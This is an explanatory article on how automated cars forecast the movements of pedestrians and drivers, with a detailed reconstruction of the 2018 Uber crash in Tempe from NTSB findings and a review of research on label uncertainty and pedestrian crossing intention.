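# Predicting what pedestrians and drivers will do: how automated cars do it and how it has failed

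## What an automated car has to predict, and why

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a car in place of a person. Some versions need a supervisor in the driving seat, while others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Much of city driving consists of predicting what other people will do in the next few seconds, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step off it, whether an oncoming driver will slow down, or whether the car in the next lane will merge first. Researchers call this motion prediction or trajectory forecasting. They use the word agent for any road user whose movement the car has to predict, whether on foot, on a bicycle or in another car.

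Driverless taxis now face this problem all day in American cities. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American service, opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities after that launch, while Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, citing Bloomberg, counted 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo does not publish its fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's estimates for the ten largest fleets add up to more than 3,600 cars, about a third of them around San Francisco. In October the company opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported extensions the same month in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando,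 San Diego and the Bay Area. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used counts published by California's regulator to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day. Amazon's Zoox runs a smaller service in San Francisco. Maxwell (2026), in *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*, reported in December that it had spread from downtown to eight more neighbourhoods. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide were already carrying passengers without drivers by 2025.

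### From sensors to steering

Suppose an automated car is approaching a junction where it will turn left. It has a green light but no green arrow, so oncoming traffic isn't held back. This is called an unprotected left turn. An oncoming car is 60 metres away. A person stands at the kerb, facing the road, on the corner of the side street where the turn will end.

Engineers have long divided the work between separate modules. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice to the DARPA Grand Challenges, the Pentagon's races for driverless vehicles, which began in 2004. The data come from cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance as a cloud of points), often radar, and a detailed map. Detection turns one instant of that data into a list of boxes, each with a position and a size, such as that of a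 person or a car. The list does not link these boxes to those from earlier instants.

Tracking software links each new list of boxes to earlier ones, giving each object a track, which is a record of its positions over time. Trackers commonly do this by extending each existing track a fraction of a second ahead and matching it to the nearest new box, so tracking already involves a very short forecast. The software calculates an object's speed and heading from its track. If it drops a track and starts a new one for the same person, it loses that person's earlier history.

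Classification labels each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or other. Many systems produce the label together with the object's box. Later steps depend on the label because, for example, a pedestrian can turn on the spot but a car cannot. Labels that kept changing were part of what went wrong in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

Now comes the forecast. Tracks, labels, the map and the state of the traffic lights go in. Out come possible future paths for each agent, usually several, with a probability for each. For the oncoming car these might be "goes straight" at 0.85 and "turns right" at 0.15; for the person at the kerb, "stays" at 0.6 and "crosses" at 0.4. Each of these distinct futures is a mode. Wang and colleagues write the task as a single function:

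p(states over the next T seconds) = f(observations over the last H seconds)

T is the prediction horizon, or how far ahead the forecast reaches. The left side is a probability distribution because the same few seconds of observation are compatible with more than one future.

The planner uses the forecasts, the route and the car's own speed and position to compare courses of action, such as turning now, creeping forward and waiting, or letting the oncoming car pass and then turning if the person has stayed put. It outputs one path with a speed at each point, which the control system converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. The whole cycle repeats several times a second.

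Each module works only with what the previous one passes on. According to Wang and colleagues, thresholds and filters between modules discard information. If a faint detection of a person falls below a cut-off, it never becomes a track, and the forecast leaves that person out. This loss of information is one reason for the growing interest in end-to-end models, which use a single trained network to turn sensor data into a driving path.

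### Why present positions are not enough

It would be simpler to leave the forecast out and brake for whatever is in the way. A little arithmetic rules this out. Set the left turn aside for a moment and let the car drive straight down a street at 30 mph, which is 13.4 metres per second, past someone standing at the kerb. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes bite and a the braking rate. The first term is ground the car covers before it starts to slow, the second the braking itself. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) give American road designers the same formula, with constants for kilometres per hour.

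For the reaction time t, *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) provides one published measurement of an automated system, 0.277 seconds for a driverless racing car, rounded here to 0.3. For the deceleration a, the Federal Highway Administration's chapter *Engineering and Technical Concepts* gives at least 0.7 g, or roughly 7 m/s², for most cars in emergency braking. With these values, the car travels 4 metres before braking and 13 metres while braking, 17 in all.

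Dividing that distance by the speed gives t + v/(2a), here about 1.3 seconds. The car must commit to stopping this long before it would reach the person, so its forecast has to be right at least that far ahead. Someone walking at an ordinary pace of about 1.4 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time, enough to get from the kerb to the middle of the near lane. A person still standing on the pavement when the car is 17 metres away can therefore be in front of it when it arrives, and a car that responds only to present positions will respond too late.

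Gentler braking or a slower reaction stretches the time considerably. The human rows below use FHWA's figures.

| At 30 mph | Delay | Braking | Stopping distance | Shortest useful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car, emergency stop | 0.3 s | 7.0 m/s² | 17 m | 1.3 s |
| Automated car, controlled stop | 0.3 s | 3.4 m/s² | 30 m | 2.3 s |
| Average human driver | 1.1 s | 5.4 m/s² | 31 m | 2.3 s |
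| Driver assumed in road design | 2.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 60 m | 4.5 s |

The top row is an optimistic minimum. It assumes a dry road and full braking from the first instant, whereas the National Academies note that human drivers usually reach their hardest braking only near the end of the stop. It also assumes an emergency stop, which passengers would not tolerate for every person on every kerb and which risks a collision from behind. Half a second of notice is often too little to avoid a collision. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into the path of driving models, checks which collisions braking alone could have prevented. With half a second to go, even braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision in 22 per cent of the cases in one of its two test sets and 28 per cent in the other.

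The left turn requires a longer forecast. If the oncoming car holds 30 mph, it covers its 60 metres in about 4.5 seconds. A turn that takes four seconds leaves about half a second to spare, and none if the other driver speeds up a little. Research datasets use forecasts of similar length. Argoverse 2, a widely used collection of about 250,000 recorded scenes from six American cities, provides five seconds of history and requires a forecast of the next six.

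### Strangers who react

The flight of a thrown ball can be predicted from its position, its velocity and the forces on it, but what a person at a kerb does next depends mainly on what they intend, which no sensor measures. Wang and colleagues divide the influences on an agent's motion into internal ones (past movement, current task, type of agent, preferences and personality) and external ones (other agents, road layout, signals and local custom). Sensors and maps supply much of the external information. Of the internal influences, the car can observe only past movement and agent type, and has to infer the rest. Someone standing at a kerb may be waiting for a gap in traffic, a bus or a friend, or may not have decided what to do. The car has only a few seconds to observe them, usually has no earlier information about them, and cannot ask.

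People also respond to what the car does. An oncoming driver who sees it nosing into the junction may brake, and a pedestrian who sees it slowing may take that as an invitation to cross. The forecast and the plan therefore depend on each other, but in the simple chain described above, information passes only from forecast to planner. Some systems address this by feeding a candidate plan back into the forecaster and predicting how others would respond to it.

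A marked crossing comes with a rule about who goes first. Without one, an automated car has much more to work out, and collisions may be much more likely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, through simulated encounters. It hit nobody in 50 cases where a person used a marked crossing. Across 33 cases without one, 79 per cent of the tests ended in a collision, compared with 2.6 per cent across 91 unprotected left turns. These rates measure the whole driving system, so they do not show how many collisions came from poor predictions. The researchers also deliberately tested a higher share of risky encounters than real traffic contains, and they accept that Autoware may not match a commercial system such as Waymo's.

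### The simplest forecast

The baseline against which researchers measure everything else is constant velocity: assume that each agent keeps its present speed and direction.

p(t + h) = p(t) + v(t)·h

Here p is position, v is velocity and h is the number of seconds ahead. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues took the velocity from the last two observed positions and used nothing else. *Road User Position Prediction in Urban Environments via Locally Weighted Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, with speed and heading as separate inputs.

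Assuming that a pedestrian will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction works surprisingly well. Schöller and colleagues tested this method on 1,950 pedestrians filmed in places such as campuses and walking zones. Its average error over 4.8 seconds was 0.39 metres, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 metres for the two best neural networks that also made a single prediction. It failed on a pedestrian who suddenly turned sharply, and it could not follow people walking in a curve.

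Cars are harder to predict than pedestrians. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, tested the constant-velocity formula on 24,984 Argoverse 2 scenes, most of them about vehicles. The error averaged 4.40 metres over the six seconds and was 11.62 metres at the end, and 85 per cent of the predictions ended more than two metres from the true position. A small neural network that received only the agent's past positions and movements cut the average to 3.11 metres. The gain was as large on straight stretches as on turns. Gadzhiev and Morochko suggest that the network had learned how vehicles brake for junctions and pull away from a stop, but they did not test this. For pedestrians the constant-velocity formula was again more accurate, with an average error of about 0.8 metres. The network may have had too little training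 on pedestrians, since one model served all road users and vehicles made up 92 per cent of the test scenes.

Assuming constant acceleration instead gave much worse predictions, with an average error of 10.24 metres. Small errors in the recorded positions cause large errors in the estimated acceleration, and the resulting error in the predicted position grows with the square of time.

The constant-velocity formula can't predict when the person at the kerb will step out. Their velocity is zero, so it forecasts that they will still be standing there one second or six seconds later. This is usually correct, and these near-zero errors lower the average. When the person does step out, the forecast is wrong from the first stride, and 0.8 metres is about the difference between standing on a kerb and standing in the road. The error is less serious for the oncoming car in the junction. If its driver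 is slowing to turn right, the formula predicts that it will go straight through, and the automated car waits unnecessarily.

Three kinds of method are meant to do better. The first keeps hand-written rules and adds goals: the software decides which manoeuvre an agent is performing, from a list such as "turn left" or "keep lane", and then draws a path to match. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that such models need little computation and are easy to interpret, but that the list must be written by hand and the parameters are difficult to tune in dense city traffic. The second kind learns patterns of movement from large sets of recordings, without such a list, and leads the current benchmarks. The third treats people as decision makers who weigh benefits against risks, such as saving a few seconds against a possible collision,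 and predicts that they will choose what serves them best. Many working systems combine the three.

### Who investigates failures

Two US federal agencies deal with crashes involving automated cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates selected crashes, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations that it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates vehicles. It investigates suspected defects and can order recalls, and since 2021 it has also collected crash reports from companies that operate automated cars. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its own vehicles must notify NHTSA. This filing is also called a recall, even when the fix is a software update and no car goes back to a garage. An NTSB report gives outside investigators' findings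 on why a crash happened, while a recall filing is largely the company's own description of what was wrong with its product.

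## How classification and tracking shape a predicted path: the 2018 Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own ADS, and an operator sat in the driving seat to supervise it. The road was dry, the streetlights were on and nothing blocked the view. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, more than twice the time needed to stop, but the car never braked for her.

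Uber gave the system's recorded data to the NTSB, whose reports let anyone follow what the software forecast from moment to moment. The main account is the board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the same investigation, describes the software in slightly different words.

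### From a label to a path

The car carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software labeled each object it tracked as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.

The software then used the label to assign the object a goal, meaning whatever that kind of object typically does in that place. An object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane generally got the goal of travelling along the lane with the traffic. The software combined this goal with the object's track to generate several possible paths, and did so again with each new position.

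This design has advantages, since most vehicles in a lane continue along it and a goal keeps a forecast sensible when the track is short or noisy. Its weaknesses appeared when an object's label changed or when an object had no goal.

When the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it lost the object's speed and direction. It then based its forecast on the new label's goal.

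The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as static and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still extend such a person's observed velocity to predict that they would cross the road, but only while it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian.

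### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling north in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking from the central reservation, on the car's left, towards the right-hand kerb. When the radar first detected her, she was about three metres into the road, where two left-turn lanes begin to form. She still had to cross the left through lane to reach the car's lane. The following table summarises the NTSB's timeline.

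| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Static | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moves along the left through lane | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | Planned to slow for a right turn at the next junction |
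| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moves along the left through lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Found no way round; suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator took the steering wheel, which switched off the ADS |
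| 0 | | | Hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The planner had slowed the car from 44 to 39 mph for a right turn at Curry Road, not in response to Herzberg.

The radar's first label was wrong, but it did estimate her speed. Four tenths of a second later, the lidar detected an unknown object, and the software lost that estimate because it treated the object as new. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the label became "vehicle", again with no history, and the forecast was static, meaning the object was expected to stay where it was. By 3.9 seconds, the software had kept the label long enough to build a short track, and it forecast a vehicle driving along the left lane. The label then began to alternate, and each change erased the track again. When the label became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, the forecast was static, and at 2.5 seconds it changed to movement along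 the left lane.

These details fit the rules only loosely. The system could assign a goal immediately to a newly labelled bicycle in a traffic lane. It did so 1.2 seconds before impact, but at 2.6 seconds it forecast the bicycle as static. The NTSB notes that the process used numerous factors that its table leaves out.

Most accounts of the crash blame the lost tracking history. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of who bears responsibility for AI-based systems, gives this explanation, which is correct but incomplete. The table shows that from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact the software classified Herzberg continuously as a bicycle, so it had about a second of tracking data showing an object moving sideways across the lane. Throughout that time it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It seems that for a bicycle in a traffic lane, the software gave the goal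 it had assigned more weight than the movement it had tracked. Keeping the history would have helped, but probably not enough by itself as long as the software had no goal that matched what she was doing.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system reclassified Herzberg as "other" again and predicted that she would stay still. She was now partly in the car's lane, and the planner produced a path around her to the right. That path was safe only if she stood still, but she was walking to the right.

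The forecast 1.2 seconds before impact was the first to show a conflict, but it too seems to have predicted the wrong kind of movement. The NTSB lists the predicted path as the car's own travel lane, which most likely means the software expected a cyclist to ride ahead in that lane. Herzberg had reached the lane by then, and the software would assign a bicycle there the goal of travelling along it. The software never forecast a person crossing the road.

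Her movement was easy to predict. A rough calculation from the NTSB's road measurements, not made by the board itself, puts her walking speed at about 1.6 metres per second. This assumes that the car hit her in the middle of its lane, which means she walked some 9 metres in 5.6 seconds. If she kept a steady pace, the constant-velocity formula applied to two of her earlier positions would have predicted that she would be in front of the car when it arrived. She was already in the road, so the software did not have to solve the much harder problem of judging whether somebody at a kerb intended to cross.

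### Could the software forecast a crossing away from a crosswalk?

A simplified version of this story circulated as soon as the NTSB released its files. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. If that were so, the software could not have recognised anyone crossing between junctions as a pedestrian.

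According to the NTSB, the software could detect and label pedestrians anywhere, but away from a crosswalk it did not assign them the goal of crossing. It could still predict their path from their observed velocity, as long as it kept labeling them as pedestrians. In Tempe, it never labeled the victim as a pedestrian, so this condition was not met.

IEEE Spectrum's simplification has a source in the NTSB's own writing. In one passage, the board states that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. That is hard to reconcile with the board's detailed description of the software and its later analysis, which both treat labelling and goals separately. The detailed description is more reliable. The investigators did not establish why the sensors and classifier failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle. They said only that identifying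 objects is a challenging task for any ADS.

Better recognition of pedestrians between crosswalks would not have fully fixed the problem, because a single correct label was not enough to forecast the path. The software also had to keep that label over time.

The software had no goal to assign to someone crossing outside a crosswalk because it assumed that people cross at crosswalks, a poor assumption for this street. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although four signs prohibited crossing, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between junctions. The company even used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, noted in a separate statement that over 70 per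 cent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75 per cent in darkness.

Arizona law required Herzberg to yield to the car, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. A forecast has to cover people's illegal behavior as well as their legal behavior.

### How early the forecast had to be right

Uber limited the ADS to a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and a maximum jerk of 5 m/s³, where jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes. A low jerk limit makes the ride smoother because the brakes come on gradually, but it also lengthens the stopping distance.

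The NTSB did not publish the following calculation, which uses Uber's limits and a round speed of 20 m/s (about 45 mph). At 5 m/s³, braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. During that time the car loses

a²/(2j) = 49/10 = 4.9 m/s

where a is the maximum deceleration and j the jerk limit. Its speed is then 15.1 m/s, and it has travelled

v·t − j·t³/6 = 28 − 2.3 = 25.7 m

with t = 1.4 seconds. From there it brakes at the full 7 m/s², which takes

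15.1²/(2·7) = 16.3 m

The total is 42 metres. At 20 m/s the car covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so it needed a correct forecast at least that long before the impact. The 0.3-second delay assumed earlier for an automated car raises the figures to 48 metres and 2.4 seconds. Without the jerk limit, the car would have needed only 29 metres plus the distance travelled during the delay.

A car can avoid hitting someone crossing its path without stopping completely, because slowing down gives the person time to get clear. The true deadline was therefore probably somewhat later than these figures suggest, but comparing them with the recorded forecasts is still useful. The distances are based on the speeds in the NTSB's table.

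| Seconds before impact | Distance left | What the forecast showed | Room to stop within Uber's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | about 50 m | A bicycle standing still in the next lane | Yes, barely |
| 1.5 | about 28 m | An unknown object, standing still, partly in the way | No |
| 1.2 | about 22 m | A bicycle in the car's lane | No |

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could still have stopped with ordinary, permitted braking, but its forecast gave it no reason to brake. It lost that chance within about half a second, while the software was treating Herzberg as a cyclist riding along the left lane. By 1.5 seconds she was visibly in the way, but the forecast indicated that steering around her would be enough. When the software recognized that a collision was imminent, the car had about half the distance it needed to stop.

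### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. When the software detected one, it held back its planned braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and calculated an alternative path, and the operator had a chance to take over. No sound or light alerted the operator when the second began.

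Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. An experimental system sometimes detects hazards that do not exist, which would make the car brake violently. The board accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable.

If the hazard was still there after one second and the car could avoid it within its braking limits, the car braked up to the maximum allowed. If the car could not avoid it, the software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown, without braking hard to make the collision less severe. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and because of communication delays, it is unclear whether the slowdown began before the operator touched the wheel. The NTSB concluded that not using emergency braking to lessen unavoidable crashes increased the risk of testing on public roads.

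Together, the rules made a late forecast very dangerous. The car would have braked if it had made a correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact. If the same forecast had come half a second later, avoiding the collision might already have counted as an emergency, and the car would not have responded for another second.

The second of action suppression probably made little difference on its own, by another rough calculation that is again not the board's. If the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, deceleration would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit Herzberg at between 35 and 39 mph, depending on the delay. Tempe police found that this car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on this road. Braking that hard after a 0.3-second delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 mph. The jerk limit therefore removed most of the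 benefit of late braking, even without action suppression.

### The probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor both "the driving environment" and the automated system, rather than the forecast, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. At the crash site four days later, a police officer at the wheel of the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away.

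The board also listed contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, supervised its operators poorly, and lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The board attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The other factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine and that Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated testing sufficiently.

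The NTSB covered Volvo's own emergency braking in a separate finding rather than in that list, although people often cite it as a cause. The XC90 came with a system that warns the driver and brakes automatically for pedestrians and cyclists, but the system switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit had no way to choose between two sets of commands. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without replacing its full capabilities removed a layer of protection and increased the risk.

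The board expected an experimental system to make mistakes, and asked who or what should have caught them. One of its findings was that Uber did not adequately manage its system's inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. The operator was the main safeguard, and she failed to catch the error. The board recognized the weakness of this safeguard, noting that research consistently shows people to be very poor at monitoring automation. Cars that now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel have no operator to catch such an error, so the software has to catch it.

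The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Ryan et al. report that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled the family's civil case out of court without admitting liability.

Oversight had changed little by the spring of 2026. The board had asked NHTSA to require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, an overview page updated in April 2026, lists both recommendations as open with an "unacceptable response". The board had also asked Arizona to require applications for testing and to have experts review them, and those two recommendations were still awaiting a response. Another developer has since acquired the Uber unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, and the board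 closed its recommendation to the company in 2024.

### Uber's fixes and two simulations

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. By then it had changed the software so that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk could be given the goal of crossing the road. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and predicted its path from these positions and the goal. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The higher limit cuts the stopping distance in the calculation above from 42 metres to 32. Volvo's braking system now stayed on, after Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency.

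Uber reported no rise in false emergency braking after these changes, which is encouraging, but its cars were driving at 25 mph or less. At 45 mph, the software has to decide to brake from farther away, with less evidence. Uber was testing at around that speed when it first worried about false alarms.

Uber also re-ran the crash in simulation at the NTSB's request, using the recorded sensor data and a September 2018 version of the software. The new version detected Herzberg and labelled her as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It forecast that she would cross into the car's path and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

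The test is good evidence that the same sensor data were sufficient for a correct forecast, but weaker evidence about which change produced the improvement. The NTSB notes that the September version contained other changes besides the ones described. The most striking improvement, a correct label at 88 metres, would not come from keeping an object's history or adding a crossing goal, so object recognition must have improved too. The company also ran the test itself, on a single case that it had every reason to study closely, and the result cannot show how the new software would handle an unfamiliar pedestrian.

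Volvo ran a different simulation to find out what its own system would have done if it had been on. Its engineers created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver didn't react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

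Volvo found that its system would have acted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. The main difference was what the car did next. A simple system that brakes hard for whatever is about to be in front of it could have made up for a bad forecast, though only at the last moment and on a dry road.

Volvo was assessing its own product, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic at night, and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. When the simulated braking began, the car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, which the NTSB gives as the top speed at which the system could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian. Physical tests lend Volvo's figures some support. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course, using the same car model at the same speed and a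 motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

### Labels that change in other systems

Uber's classifier was immature, but labels also change in other systems. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021), Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues examined 1,118 hours of driving data that Lyft recorded in Palo Alto. The most probable label changed for 2.1 per cent of agents while the car was observing them. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a known class, but about 14,500 agents switched from one known class to another. In one scene, a pedestrian waiting to cross right beside the recording vehicle was labelled as a car.

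Ivanovic and colleagues tried smoothing the labels with a majority vote over half a second, but this corrected only 1 to 3 per cent of the switches because wrong labels usually lasted longer. A longer window would correct more errors but would also delay correct changes, and a car at 45 mph travels about 10 metres in half a second.

Another approach is to set a requirement that engineers can test. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to motivate a rule that the system must give every new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. Uber's system broke this rule repeatedly in under five seconds. A looser version requires the correct class in at least four frames out of five. The strict rule requires a stable class but not a correct one, so a system that called Herzberg a bicycle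 from start to finish would have passed, and might still have forecast that she would ride along the left lane.

Most classifiers calculate a probability for every class, but most forecasters receive only the most likely class. Ivanovic and colleagues proposed a model, HAICU, that receives all the probabilities, say 0.5 for bicycle, 0.3 for pedestrian and 0.2 for vehicle, along with the object's position, velocity and acceleration at each moment. When the most likely class changes, the probabilities shift but the track continues. HAICU also uses one motion model for every agent, which allows movement in any direction, because the researchers did not want to impose a car's limits on something that might be a person.

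Lyft's data were of little use for testing whether class probabilities improve forecasts, because the classifier was nearly always certain, even when it was wrong. On average it gave its top class a probability of more than 90 per cent. The group therefore released PUP, a new dataset of 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo with raw, unsmoothed class probabilities. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues compared HAICU on these scenes with Trajectron++, a near-identical model without the class probabilities, in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026). Each model drew five forecasts per agent, and the score counted only the closest. Over three seconds the average error was 0.63 metres with the probabilities, 0.72 without them and 1.29 for a forecast that assumed constant velocity. Over eight seconds the errors were 5.00, 5.62 and 5.17 metres respectively,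 with standard errors of nearly 0.4, so at that range the advantage is uncertain and constant velocity does about as well.

Shah and colleagues also connected both models to the same planner and tested it in closed-loop simulation on the nuPlan benchmark. They report that the planner handled complex scenes better with HAICU's forecasts, while with the other model it swerved hard to avoid badly calibrated forecasts. But the nuPlan data contain no class probabilities, so HAICU could not use its main advantage, and the test provides little evidence of how much a car gains when its forecaster accounts for uncertain labels. Eight years after Tempe, they write, most trajectory predictors still do not account for this uncertainty.

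## What it means to label a pedestrian's intention to cross

A person standing at the kerb shows almost no movement that a forecaster can use, unlike Elaine Herzberg, who was already walking across the road. To predict whether someone at the kerb will step out, researchers train models on recordings in which somebody has labelled each pedestrian. The label can record whether the person wanted to cross or whether they did. Many papers treat these as the same, although they often differ for the same person.

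### Why intention has no ground truth

*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) defines crossing intention as a state of mind that comes before the crossing action and may or may not lead to it. The action is the pedestrian crossing the road in front of the car, which a camera can record. Someone who wants to reach a shop on the far side still intends to cross while waiting for a gap or walking to a traffic light, and the traffic affects only when and where they cross.

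Researchers score a model against ground truth, meaning answers they know to be correct. For a crossing action, the rest of the video shows whether the pedestrian crossed. In *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) considered ground truth for intention infeasible to collect, because someone would have to interview people on the street and watch what they did after the car had passed. As a substitute, researchers either record what the person later did or show the video to observers and ask what the person seemed to want.

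A paper's title rarely shows which substitute it uses. Rasouli and Kotseruba found that the literature used "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often, and that both terms nearly always meant predicting actions. Some recent papers still use "intention" this way. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) presents a model of "crossing intention" that predicts whether a pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds later, and *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in much the same way. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intention, which is the pedestrian's internal decision, from crossing prediction, which forecasts whether the pedestrian will be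 on the road.

### JAAD: what people did

Researchers at York University in Toronto began by studying behaviour. Their dataset, JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), has 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds, cut from about 240 hours of driving footage. Of these, 60 are from North America and 286 from Europe, mostly Ukraine (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017, *Are They Going to Cross?*). The weather ranges from clear skies to heavy snow.

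Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016), in *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, used event-logging software to mark when each action began and ended. The tags show whether a pedestrian was standing or walking before crossing, whether they looked at the traffic for more than a second or only glanced, and how they responded to the car, for instance by stopping, speeding up or making a hand gesture. Other tags cover the driver. The paper's sample timeline has no tag for what the pedestrian wanted. It shows a woman starting across a car park without looking and the driver slowing, after which she turns to check, sees the car yielding and walks on.

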